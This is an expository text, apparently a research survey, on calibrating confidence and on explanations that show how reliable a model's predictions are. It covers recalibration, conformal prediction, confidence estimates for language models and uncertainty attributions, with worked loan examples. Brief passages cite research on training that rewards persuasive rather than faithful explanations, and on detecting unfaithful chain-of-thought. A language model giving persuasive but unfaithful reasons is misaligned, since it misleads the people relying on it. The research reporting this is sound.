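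Confidence was a weak guide to which explanations were poor. Its AUC was 0.62 on data about breast cancer surgery and 0.58 on the census income data that Zhang and colleagues had used. On sleep data it was 0.24, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means that in about three quarters of pairs of one poor and one adequate explanation, the poor one belonged to the more confident prediction. In the football study, which used participants' ratings to identify poor explanations, confidence had an AUC of 0.46 and the trained filter had 0.64.

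A system that hides only doubtful predictions or only poor explanations will therefore still show many of the other, so Stradiotti and colleagues recommend combining the two filters. Their benchmark uses a label that merges faithfulness, stability and plausibility, so its results cannot show which of these is unrelated to confidence. The benchmark also compares explanation quality with the model's confidence, not with whether its predictions were correct, and the two can differ if the model is overconfident.

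### What explanations should be for

One position is that an explanation should only describe the model, and that a separate display should show how reliable the prediction is. Each claim can then be tested separately. A reader who sees a weak explanation knows that the model's reasons were weak, and does not have to wonder whether a designer weakened it to discourage them. Jacovi and Goldberg do not discuss how to display confidence, but they describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the judge believes that the explanation shows the model's reasoning, the judge may act on that belief, with legal consequences. They say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The confidence score worked and the chart did not in the 2020 experiment, which also supports using a separate display.

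The opposing position judges an explanation by how well it helps the reader make a decision. Wang and Yin drew three requirements for a good explanation from earlier research: it should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise its uncertainty, and support calibrated trust. Improving understanding alone is not enough. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses these requirements to interpret its finding that explanations based on logical units added nothing to a tutorial that had improved people's reliance on an AI. The explanations may have helped people understand the system without helping them see when it was unsure. This is a guess, because the study did not ask participants how well they understood the explanations.

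Jacovi and colleagues make a more precise argument for this position. They imagine a classifier that seems untrustworthy because it is right only half the time on two equally common classes, the same as guessing. If an explanation reveals that the errors are concentrated in certain groups of cases, a user can rely on the model for the other groups, although its accuracy has not changed. On this view, trusting a model to be correct depends on being able to see what separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and an explanation that doesn't show this omits what the user most needs. They also argue that explanations should create distrust when the model deserves it.

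This is a strong argument for giving users information about reliability, but a weaker one for putting it in the explanation, since Jacovi and colleagues themselves note that calibrated probabilities can have the same effect. Including it in the explanation makes the most sense when a number is not enough, for instance when users need to know which kinds of applicant the model misjudges to decide what to check.

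A third approach treats certainty as one desirable property among many. *Perturbation-based explanations of prediction models* (Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, 2018) lists it beside properties such as novelty (whether the case lies far from the training data) and representativeness (how many cases the explanation covers). *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2023) lists twelve properties, one of which concerns probability information in the explanation. Such lists prevent a developer from mistaking success on one property for success on all. However, they don't provide a way to resolve conflicts between properties, and a high average score can hide a failure on the property that matters to the user. Certainty in these lists usually means the model's own confidence, so an explanation could perfectly reflect an overconfident model's confidence and still mislead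 people about the model's reliability.

The most defensible course is to test the goals separately but allow one display to serve both. A bank could show the loan officer a faithful account of the role of income, followed by a sentence stating that the model has often been wrong about seasonal workers. The account of income can be checked against the model's behaviour, and the added sentence against its past accuracy. The wording makes clear which is which. The postcode warning fails because it presents information about the model's reliability as a reason for its prediction.

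### Where the goals support each other and where they conflict

Faithfulness helps tracking when the model's reasoning contains a visible sign of trouble. For example, one image classifier mistook huskies for wolves because of snow in the background. A faithful explanation exposed the fault, while a plausible one about ears and fur would have hidden it. Jacovi and colleagues add that the reader must have some idea of what good reasoning on the task looks like. A layperson may understand every step of a simple medical model but be unable to tell whether the steps make sense.

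Faithfulness can also help an explanation track reliability when the model is undecided. Mayne and colleagues found that some models gave different answers to the same question on repeated runs, and point out that a perfectly faithful explanation would report this. They write that they never see such a report, although their examples include a GPT-5.2 explanation that describes its choice between two outcomes as arbitrary. Explanations that included this indecision would be more faithful, and they would track reliability better wherever undecided models are more often wrong.

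Tracking and faithfulness conflict when the model is confidently wrong. Nothing in the model's computation signals the error, so a warning has to draw on outside information, such as the model's past record on similar cases. An explanation restricted to the model's reasons can't include that warning.

Acceptance and tracking need each other up to a point, because an explanation that people ignore cannot change what they do. Beyond that point they conflict, because a company that counts how often people agree with the model will prefer an explanation that persuades them to accept its errors as well. Zhang and colleagues go further and call it deceptive to raise trust in an inferior model. The same problem arises in training. Cheah and colleagues object to a method that rewards a language model when its explanation leads an outside judge to the correct answer, because the reward favours persuasive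 reasons over the ones that led to the model's answer. A reward based on listeners' judgements can serve tracking only if it also penalises the model for convincing them of something false.

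## Estimating how reliable a prediction is

An explanation can track a model's reliability only if it is based on a sound estimate of that reliability. For example, a bank has to find out that its model misjudges seasonal workers before it can warn its loan officers about the problem. Better charts or wording cannot make up for a bad estimate.

### How much information an explanation can carry

Many explanation methods use only the model and the input. For a fixed model, the input x then determines the explanation e. Someone who already knows how the true label y depends on x will therefore learn nothing more about y from e:

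P(y | x, e) = P(y | x)

This is the reasoning behind the data-processing inequality in information theory. Processing data can lose information about something else but cannot create it. Randomness in the explanation method doesn't help, because random numbers are unrelated to whether an applicant will repay.

The confidence score has the same limit, since the model also computes it from the input. But the score is a single number, and an explanation may keep information about the input that the score loses. Suppose a model gives 100 loan predictions a confidence of 0.8. In 50 of them, income has the longest bar in the explanation's chart, and 48 of those predictions (96%) are right. In the other 50, years at the current address has the longest bar, and 32 (64%) are right. Confidence matches the overall accuracy of 80%, but the longest bar separates the more accurate group from the less accurate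 one.

Nobody could work out those two rates from the bars alone. Suppose two towns have identical applicants and use the same model, but the main employer in one town closes and many borrowers there default. The scores and charts are the same in both towns, but the error rates differ. Detecting the difference requires labelled cases, meaning past cases with known outcomes.

The equation describes a reader who knows the odds perfectly. A loan officer who can't work out the odds from eight raw attributes may still learn a lot from an explanation that contains no new information.

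### Recalibration on held-out data

A model learns its confidence from labelled data, but models usually fit their training cases more closely than new ones. Recalibration keeps the model unchanged and uses labelled cases held out from training to map its confidence scores to observed rates of correct predictions.

Platt scaling adjusts a model's confidence score using two fitted numbers, a and b. It converts the score to log-odds, multiplies by a, adds b and converts back. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Histogram binning groups scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct predictions in its bin. The number of bins matters, as van der Laan and Alaa (2025) explain in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, because a single bin gives every case the same probability and one case per bin only reproduces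 the noise in the data. Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data by finding the step function that best fits the outcomes while never giving a higher score a lower probability.

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling (with a positive slope a) keep the scores in order, though isotonic regression can create ties. They can correct scores squeezed into the range from 0.97 to 0.99, but they can't help much if right and wrong predictions have similar scores.

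Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, recalibrated a model that judges whether answers to maths problems are correct, and found that about 100 labelled answers were enough for its best results. With the 1,024 labels used in their main experiment, the judge's ECE was 0.074 on answers from a model that was still in training. The quality of the original score still mattered after recalibration, since the ordinary token probabilities of the judge's underlying language model had an ECE of 0.141 when recalibrated in the same way.

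### Venn-Abers prediction

Isotonic regression returns a single number even when it is fitted to very few cases. Venn-Abers prediction, which Vovk and Petej introduced in 2012, runs the fit twice to show how much that number depends on the scarce data.

The ten predictions from the background section can serve as the labelled cases. The model was right on all four predictions with a confidence of 0.9, two of the three at 0.8 and one of the three at 0.6. It now makes a new prediction with a confidence of 0.8.

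1. Add the new prediction to the ten cases as if it were wrong, and fit isotonic regression. Two of the four cases at 0.8 are now right, so the fitted probability is 0.50.
2. Add it as if it were right, and fit again. Three of four are right, so the probability is 0.75.
3. Report the interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

The rule about order matters if the new confidence is 0.95, higher than any past score. Counting the prediction as wrong would give 0.95 a lower success rate than 0.9, which would break the rule. The fit therefore merges the prediction with the four cases at 0.9, giving a success rate of four out of five, or 0.80. Counting the prediction as right gives 1.00.

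One of the two labels must be true, so one of the two fits used correct data. The probability from that fit is perfectly calibrated, however few cases there are, if the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning it could equally well have come at any point in the sequence. This calibration holds on average over possible sets of labelled cases, and nobody knows in advance which end of the interval is the calibrated probability. With 100 cases in the same proportions, the interval at 0.8 would shrink to between 0.65 and 0.68.

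For a display that needs one number, van der Laan and Alaa (2024), in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, pull the midpoint towards the overall success rate, and pull harder when the interval is wide:

midpoint + width × (overall rate − midpoint) = 0.625 + 0.25 × (0.70 − 0.625) ≈ 0.64

The interval's width reflects a shortage of labelled cases near that score, not how unusual the applicant is, so two applicants with the same score get the same interval even if one has an occupation that never appeared in the training data. The Calibrated Explanations method includes these intervals in feature-based explanations.

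### Conformal prediction and its coverage promise

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out the simplest version, which works as follows for the loan model.

1. Hold back 99 labelled cases. For each, compute a score for how surprising the true outcome was, such as one minus the probability that the model gave it.
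2. Sort the scores. For 90% coverage, take the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new applicant, keep every outcome with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

An applicant with a 0.90 probability of repaying and a 0.10 probability of defaulting gets the set {repays}. One with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 gets {repays, defaults}, so the loan officer knows that neither outcome can be ruled out from the model's prediction.

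If the new case is exchangeable with the 99, the set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, though its sets will be larger. But the 90% is an average over applicants. Suppose that 50 of 100 sets contain both outcomes and the other 50 contain only one. The sets with both outcomes always include the true one, so if ten sets are wrong, all ten are among the single-outcome sets, which are therefore wrong 20% of the time. A loan officer who sees the set {repays} therefore can't assume that the applicant has a 90% chance of repaying.

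Average coverage can also hide poor coverage for one group. If the sets contain the true outcome for 95% of 900 salaried applicants but only 45% of 100 seasonal workers, overall coverage is exactly 90%. Van der Laan and Alaa point out that earlier research proved no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data. A bank can get a weaker guarantee by naming groups in advance and computing a separate cut-off for each. With many groups, however, the sets or intervals can become too wide to be useful.

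For numerical predictions, the simplest version adds the same margin to every case, such as £2,000 either way, so it doesn't show which predictions are less reliable. Other scores produce margins that vary between cases, and some explanation methods attribute the width of these margins to features.

### Ensembles and distance from the training data

Recalibration and Venn-Abers prediction use only the model's score for a case. An ensemble adds a second source of evidence: how much several versions of the model, usually trained from different random starting points, disagree. This evidence is limited because the versions learn from similar data and can make the same mistake.

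In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles on retinal scans that showed conditions absent from the training data. Disagreement between the models separated these scans from familiar ones no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. Entropy, which measures how evenly one model spreads its probability over the classes, had an AUC of 0.39 because the model's predictions tended to be more confident for the new conditions than for the familiar ones.

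Their own method reached 0.98. It trains an extra component to rebuild the input from the model's internal features, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are harder to rebuild. It gives more weight to errors in features with large attributions. Its advantage was much smaller when predicting which classifications were wrong. On retinal scans its AUC was 0.79, against 0.76 for the ensemble, and on colorectal cancer data it tied with entropy at 0.81.

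Other methods measure how close an input is to the training data. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) describes a score based on how typical an image is of each class. The score fell as the researchers distorted the images, while the network's ordinary confidence stayed high. *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (2017) uses the density of training cases around the input in the network's internal representation. Distance can warn of an unreliable prediction, but it doesn't translate directly into an error rate. A typical applicant can still default, and an unusual one can be easy to classify, so the bank again needs labelled cases to learn how often predictions at a given distance are wrong.

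### Confidence estimates for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. The simplest estimate of reliability multiplies or averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This combines certainty about the facts with certainty about the wording, since a model that could phrase the same answer in five ways may give each phrasing a low probability. Many methods also require token probabilities or other internal data that users of commercial models can't access, including 16 of the 27 methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares.

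Another approach is to ask the model about its own answer. The prompt can ask for a confidence score from 0 to 100, or it can ask whether the answer is true and use the probability that the model assigns to the token "True" as the estimate. Results for the true-or-false check are mixed. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the check gave the small model Phi-2 an ECE of 0.06 on science questions, compared with 0.13 for average token probability. But in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), its AUC was only 0.51 to 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables. For a Gemini model, its AUC was 0.51, compared with 0.81 when the prompt asked for a number. The two results are compatible because the first concerns calibration and the second discrimination, but they are a reason to test the check on each new task.

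A third estimate samples several answers to the same question and measures how often they agree. It fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares it with the other two on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the true-or-false check. Stated confidence worked better for choosing which questions to leave unanswered. Fifty questions are too few to establish any of these differences, and no signal was reliable enough to use alone.

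Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing and, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), harms calibration. The method in that paper subtracts a penalty, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), known as the Brier score. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

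p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by stating q = p. Its expected reward is then p², so it still gains from being right more often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the choice of penalty matters. A logarithmic penalty also rewards accurate confidence, but it has no upper limit. If a model had a 50% chance of being right and said so, its expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. With the Brier score, the expected reward for a guess with accurate confidence is never below 0. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and adds confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

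The same stated confidence can still correspond to quite different accuracy depending on the model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests six models on one narrow task, attributing three written answers to authors of different ages. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 76% of the time with an average confidence of 87%. Three others did no better than guessing but gave average confidences of 73% to 88%.

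### Explanations and internal traces as predictors of error

An explanation can contain more information than the confidence score, so some researchers have tried to estimate reliability from it. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) uses attributions to test how fragile a prediction is. The method makes altered copies of the input by resetting features to a neutral baseline. It picks a feature more often if its attribution is large relative to its value, because those features are the most likely to change the prediction. The confidence is the share of copies that keep the original prediction, so 88 out of 100 gives 0.88. In one example, a sticker designed to fool the model made it classify a picture of a sailing boat as a banana. When the method masked the most influential pixels, the model classified many of the copies as a boat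 again.

One test used a model that reads handwritten digits. The score was above 0.85 for 70% of digits, 26% of images of letters and 19% of images of clothing. Every answer about clothing is wrong, because the model can only answer with a digit. A cut-off at 0.85 would reject 81% of the clothing images, but also 30% of the ordinary digits. The paper compares the method with recalibrated confidence only in a plot for rotated digits, so the size of its gain over plain confidence is unclear. The method needs no labelled cases, so a score of 0.88 does not mean an 88% chance of being right, and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

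In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) took a model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and gave it three unfamiliar kinds of question. For each answer, they computed word attributions and added them up by part of speech and by whether the word came from the question or the passage. They suspected, for example, that a model that ignores the proper nouns in a question is more likely to be wrong. They then trained a second model on 500 labelled answers to learn which patterns in these totals went with errors.

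In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of the language model Llama 3.1 8B with components that do nearly the same computation using a small number of interpretable features. For each step of the model's written reasoning, they built a graph showing which features influenced other features and the output. They trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as its density and how strongly its features were active.

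The table compares both methods with plain confidence and with the best alternative that used neither attributions nor graphs. All values are out of 100. Ye and Durrett's values are the average answer quality, over all possible cut-offs, when the model answers only the questions ranked safest. Zhao and colleagues' values are AUCs.

| Study | Task | Plain confidence | Best alternative | With attributions or graphs |
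|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Durrett | Passages with a misleading sentence added | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| Ye and Durrett | Trivia questions | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| Ye and Durrett | Questions needing several steps | 75.7 | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Arithmetic | 61.9 | 76.5 | 92.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Logical expressions | 58.8 | 58.8 | 75.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | School maths problems | 54.9 | 62.6 | 70.2 |

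Explanations therefore contain information about errors that confidence misses, but how much they add depends on the comparison. Ye and Durrett's best alternatives to attributions learned from the same 500 labels and simple features of the text. On the misleading passages, the labels and simple features account for half of the 13-point gain over plain confidence, and attributions account for the other half. On a related task, judging whether a sentence answers a question, plain confidence had an AUC of 0.41. Labels and simple features raised it to 0.82, and attributions added less than a point. A developer with access to the model may do better by using the 500 labels to train it further. On the misleading passages, plain confidence from the retrained model scored 92.7.

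Labels alone cannot explain the improvement from using graphs, because Zhao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's raw internal activity, and these had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.56. In one case, they traced an error to its cause. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 and then multiplied by 7 too early. When they switched off a single feature associated with multiplication, the model got the right answer. But to catch 95% of the wrong steps in school maths problems, the graph-based classifier would also flag 80% of the correct ones, and the researchers think the method takes too much computation for routine use.

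It is also unclear how widely such patterns occur. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 57 failures in coding, maths and instruction-following, 23 of them with detailed graphs, and finds no clearly separate types of failure. It doesn't compare failures with successes, so it doesn't rule out a general sign of error. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses similar graphs to detect unfaithful reasoning, rather than wrong answers, by comparing a model's computation with its written reasoning.

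These results don't show that a person could see the warning signs. Ye and Durrett needed a trained model to find the patterns in their attributions, and a graph of internal features would mean little to a loan officer. Such a detector outputs another estimate of reliability, which a designer still has to present to the reader.

### Subgroups and distribution shift

An estimate of reliability can be right on average but badly wrong for the people it matters to most. For example, a bank might have 1,000 labelled predictions that an applicant will repay, each with a confidence of 0.90.

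| Group | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried workers | 800 | 760 | 95% | 90% |
| Seasonal workers | 200 | 140 | 70% | 90% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |

The ECE is zero, and recalibration on all 1,000 cases would change nothing. The Venn-Abers interval runs from 900/1,001 to 901/1,001, so it is about 0.001 wide. The interval is correct for an applicant drawn at random from the whole pool but 20 points too high for a seasonal worker. An explanation based on this estimate would reassure the loan officer about predictions for seasonal workers, where a warning is needed.

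Recalibrating each group separately fixes this if the bank records who does seasonal work and has enough cases. With 20 seasonal workers, 14 of whom repaid, the interval would run from 0.67 to 0.71. Van der Laan and Alaa extend the Venn-Abers approach to calibration across many subgroups at once. If nobody has thought of seasonal work as a category, attributions may help find the group, provided the model treats those applicants differently.

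This kind of hidden error becomes visible when the mix of cases changes. If the bank opens a branch in a resort town where 60% of applicants are seasonal workers, accuracy falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, while the displayed confidence stays at 90%. The guarantees of Venn-Abers and conformal prediction also no longer hold, because the new applicants are not exchangeable with the labelled cases.

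The same thing happens in experiments. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was well calibrated over a broad set of maths problems, but on problems that the model being trained mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training that improves stated confidence. Averaged over sampled answers that agreed, the ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. Calibration on unfamiliar questions after training was therefore no better than it had been on familiar ones before training.

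Error detectors built on explanations can also do poorly on tasks they weren't trained on. When Zhao and colleagues trained their classifier on arithmetic and tested it on school maths problems, its AUC was 0.57, below the 0.63 of a simple score that needs no training. Training on all three tasks together raised it to 0.71. Ye and Durrett's detector transferred between trivia and multi-step questions, but not to or from the passages with misleading sentences.

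If only the mix of applicants has changed, and the bank knows the new mix, it can give more weight to old cases from growing groups. That won't work if the same kind of applicant has become more likely to default, as in the town that lost its main employer. The bank then needs new outcomes, which can take years to arrive.

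## Feature-based explanations that show uncertainty and its sources

A designer with a sound estimate of reliability can show it beside the explanation or make it part of the explanation. Feature-based explanations include it in three ways. Some give a margin of uncertainty for each feature's contribution, some divide the prediction's uncertainty among the features instead of the prediction itself, and some show what change to the case would make the model more confident.

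### Uncertain predictions and uncertain explanations

Suppose a bank trains its loan model twice, on different samples of past applicants, and both versions give the same applicant a 0.90 probability of repaying.

| | Base value | Income | Job tenure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.60 | +0.25 | +0.05 | 0.90 |
| Version 2 | 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.25 | 0.90 |

The two versions make the same prediction, but their explanations for it differ. If uncertainty is measured by how much the versions differ, the explanation is uncertain but the prediction is not.

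An explanation can also be perfectly repeatable when the prediction is uncertain. An attribution method that involves no random sampling will draw exactly the same bars each time it explains the same prediction of 0.52, which is close to a coin flip. If a chart displayed margins for how much the bars vary, they would be very narrow, and a loan officer who took them as a sign of a safe prediction would be wrong.

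Feature attributions can vary because the method samples at random, because retraining would produce a different model, or because the inputs contain measurement error. None of these is the same as the chance that the prediction is wrong, so error bars on a chart need a label identifying what they represent.

### Calibrated Explanations

*Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Calibrated Explanations, which attaches calibrated uncertainty to both the prediction and each feature's weight. The following example uses invented numbers for a loan applicant.

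1. Hold back some labelled cases and use them to compute the applicant's Venn-Abers interval, say 0.50 to 0.75. The single estimate is upper / (1 − lower + upper) = 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60.
2. Change the applicant's income to other values and leave everything else alone. Calibrate the model's output for each altered version and average the results. Suppose the average is 0.45, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.55.
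3. Subtract to get the weight of income: 0.60 − 0.45 = +0.15.
4. Subtract the ends of the interval in the same way, which gives a range for the weight of +0.05 to +0.20.
5. Attach a condition that is true of the applicant, such as "income above £30,000", and repeat the steps for the other features.

If the altered versions for job tenure average 0.58, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.72, the weight of tenure is +0.02 with a range from −0.12 to +0.15. The loan officer can see that income supports the prediction, and that the data are not enough to tell whether tenure supports it or counts against it. Because the method changes each feature separately, the weights do not add up to the prediction as Shapley values do.

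The main advantage is that the bars explain the calibrated probability, so if an overconfident model returns 0.95 where the labelled cases support only 0.60, the bars explain the 0.60. This makes them slightly less faithful to the model. Venn-Abers calibration turns scores into probabilities in steps, so if a lower income moves the raw score from 0.86 to 0.82 and both scores fall on the same step, income gets a weight of zero even though it changed the model's score.

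The ranges also have two limitations. First, Step 4 treats the 0.60 as exact, so the range for a weight leaves out the uncertainty in the applicant's own probability. Second, the Venn-Abers guarantee covers cases like the labelled ones, but the altered applicants are made up, and some may be unrealistic (a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, for instance). Löfström and colleagues leave the problem of unrealistic alterations to future work.

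### The fast version

Altering each new applicant's feature values is slow, so the fast version alters the held-back cases once, in advance. For each feature, it shuffles that feature's values or adds noise to them, then fits a separate calibrator to the result. When an applicant arrives, the model computes one score, and each calibrator converts it to a probability. A feature's weight is the difference between its calibrator's probability and the ordinary calibrated probability.

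Across 25 data sets, this cut the average time for an explanation from 0.220 to 0.002 seconds. A few slow data sets inflate that hundredfold gain; the median gain is about thirtyfold. Preparation takes about 25 times longer than before, but still only about a thousandth of a second. The fast version omits the conditions and the joint effects of several features, and it cannot show how the prediction would change if a feature changed.

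A less visible drawback is that the fast calculation, as published, uses nothing about the applicant except the model's score. Two applicants with the same score would therefore get identical bars, even if one has a high income and the other has spent 20 years in the same job. Such a chart cannot add any information about reliability to what the score already contains, and it is doubtful whether it explains the individual at all. Löfström and colleagues acknowledge a related fault for ordinary numerical predictions, where the bars keep the same proportions in every case, and they recommend the fast version only for probabilities.

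They also measured how much the weight of the most important feature varies, on 31 data sets with numerical outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. For explanations of the probability that an outcome falls below a threshold, changing only the random seed produced an average variance of 0.0048 with the full method and 0.0042 with the fast one. Both correspond to a standard deviation of nearly seven percentage points. Redrawing the data and retraining the model raised the median variance to 0.019 with the full method and 0.0064 with the fast one, which correspond to standard deviations of about 14 and eight points. The ranges in a chart come from a single calibrated model and don't include this variation.

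For ordinary numerical predictions, the fast version varied less under retraining than the full version, LIME or Shapley values. But its bars are least informative in this setting, so low variation is not always a merit.

### Showing or suppressing uncertain inputs

A prediction can be uncertain because its inputs are imprecise, as when a sensor is noisy or an applicant has estimated their income. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) compared two ways for an attribution chart to handle such inputs. Participants judged the quality of wines from five chemical measurements, two of which (alcohol and vinegar taint) were imprecise.

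One approach samples many possible true values of a feature from its known measurement error, computes the feature's contribution to the prediction for each value, and prints the spread beside the bar showing that contribution. If each extra percentage point of alcohol adds two points to a wine's predicted score, an error of ±1 percentage point in the alcohol reading becomes ±2 points in alcohol's contribution.

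The other approach suppresses it. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the fit of LIME's simple linear model,

λ × Σ (σᵢ × wᵢ)²

where σᵢ is the measurement uncertainty of feature *i*, wᵢ is its weight in the linear model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fit then gives imprecise features smaller weights and shifts some of the credit to others. For one wine, the contribution of alcohol fell from +2.5 to +1.3, while that of sulphites rose from +0.9 to +1.4.

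The analysis covered 131 people, each of whom used two of five versions of the system to accept or reject 15 wines per version. Showing the uncertainty slowed people down, from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds per wine, and improved neither their decisions nor their trust compared with an ordinary chart. Suppressing it led to 1.3 more correct decisions out of 15 than the average of 12.6 with an ordinary chart. Average trust also rose, from 1.35 to 1.92 on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree".

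These gains are weak evidence of calibrated trust, because Wang and colleagues chose only wines that the system placed on the correct side of the cut-off, so following it always led to the right decision. They state that they did not test whether trust was appropriate.

Suppression may work against tracking. An imprecise reading is a reason for caution, but suppression makes it look less important even though the predictor relies on it as much as before. Participants' own margins of error fell from 1.21 times the system's to 0.97 times, although the wine measurements were no more precise. One interviewee trusted the suppressed version more because "it will eliminate the uncertainty in Alcohol and Vinegar Taint measurement", but suppression does not remove that uncertainty. Participants could switch to the unsuppressed chart, but that did not prevent the misreading. It would be more honest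 to apply the penalty when training the predictor, so that the model depends less on imprecise inputs. Wang and colleagues tried this only in simulation, because it would have changed the predictions as well as the charts.

Showing the uncertainty also caused misreadings. One of the 12 interviewees raised his estimate of the overall uncertainty after seeing it broken down by feature, although the total had not changed. Another disagreed with a slightly negative contribution of −0.1, noticed that its margin was ±1.0, and took the margin as a reason to raise her score by a full point.

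### Dividing up the entropy

A feature can support a prediction and make it uncertain at the same time. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an exceptionally large house. The house's size is an important reason for the predicted price, but it also makes that price uncertain because the model was trained on few houses that large. An ordinary attribution shows only how size affects the predicted price, whereas an *uncertainty attribution* assigns each feature a share of the uncertainty.

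Shapley values can provide the shares, since they can divide any quantity that has a value for every set of known features. One such quantity is entropy, which for a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is one bit for a coin flip and zero when the outcome is certain. Suppose a loan prediction depends on two features, a high income (A) and a seasonal contract (B).

| Known features | Probability of repaying | Entropy in bits |
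|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.469 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.971 |

If A (the income) is added first, it lowers the entropy by 0.531, and adding B (the seasonal contract) then raises it by 0.502. If B is added first, the entropy doesn't change, and adding A then lowers it by 0.029. Averaged over the two orders, A changes the entropy by −0.28 and B by +0.25. The income alone would make the prediction much more certain, but the seasonal contract reverses most of that effect.

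Ordinary Shapley values for the same prediction are +0.25 for A and −0.15 for B. A reader can't tell from the −0.15 alone that B adds uncertainty. B adds uncertainty here because it pulls the probability down towards 0.5, but the same −0.15 would make a prediction of 0.4 more certain.

This calculation requires the probability of repaying given A alone, given B alone, and so on for every set of features, which is hard to estimate when there are many features. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a more practical form from an earlier method, InfoSHAP. It fills in the unknown features with values from the data, computes the entropy of the prediction for each completed input, and averages the entropies.

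The first form starts from the entropy of the average prediction, while the practical form starts from the average entropy of the predictions. Suppose half of a bank's applicants get a probability of 0.9 and the other half get 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of one bit, but the average entropy is only 0.469 bits. For an applicant at 0.6, whose prediction has an entropy of 0.971 bits, the contributions add up to 0.971 − 1 = −0.029 in the first form and 0.971 − 0.469 = +0.502 in the practical one. A positive total in the practical form means that the case is more uncertain than the average case, and readers need to know this to interpret the sign.

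Koenen and colleagues also extend the method to forecasts with several parts. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 for rain at noon and 0.5 for rain at one o'clock. If the two hours are independent, their joint entropy is two bits. If a weather front guarantees that both hours will be wet or both dry, the joint entropy is only one bit, although each hour on its own is as uncertain as before. An attribution of the joint entropy credits the front with this one-bit reduction, whereas an attribution that treats the hours separately assigns it zero.

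Entropy measures only the uncertainty in the model's predicted probabilities. The overconfident predictions about seasonal workers each have a confidence of 0.95, so their entropy is only 0.29 bits. Dividing that entropy among the features will not warn the reader that the predictions are overconfident, however it is done.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach attributes the disagreement within an ensemble to individual features. Schiller and colleagues evaluate a version that Bley and colleagues published in 2025. It explains each model's prediction separately and uses the variance of a feature's contributions across the models as that feature's share of the uncertainty.

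This turns the uncertainty of the explanation into an explanation of the uncertainty, which is valid only under certain conditions. In the table with two versions of the loan model, income contributes 0.25 and 0.05, a variance of 0.01, and tenure has the same variance. Both features therefore get a positive share of the uncertainty, though the two predictions are identical. The missing part is the covariance. It is −0.01, because one contribution rises when the other falls, and it counts twice:

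0.01 + 0.01 − 2 × 0.01 = 0

With the covariances included, the parts add up to the variance of the prediction. The variances alone may not.

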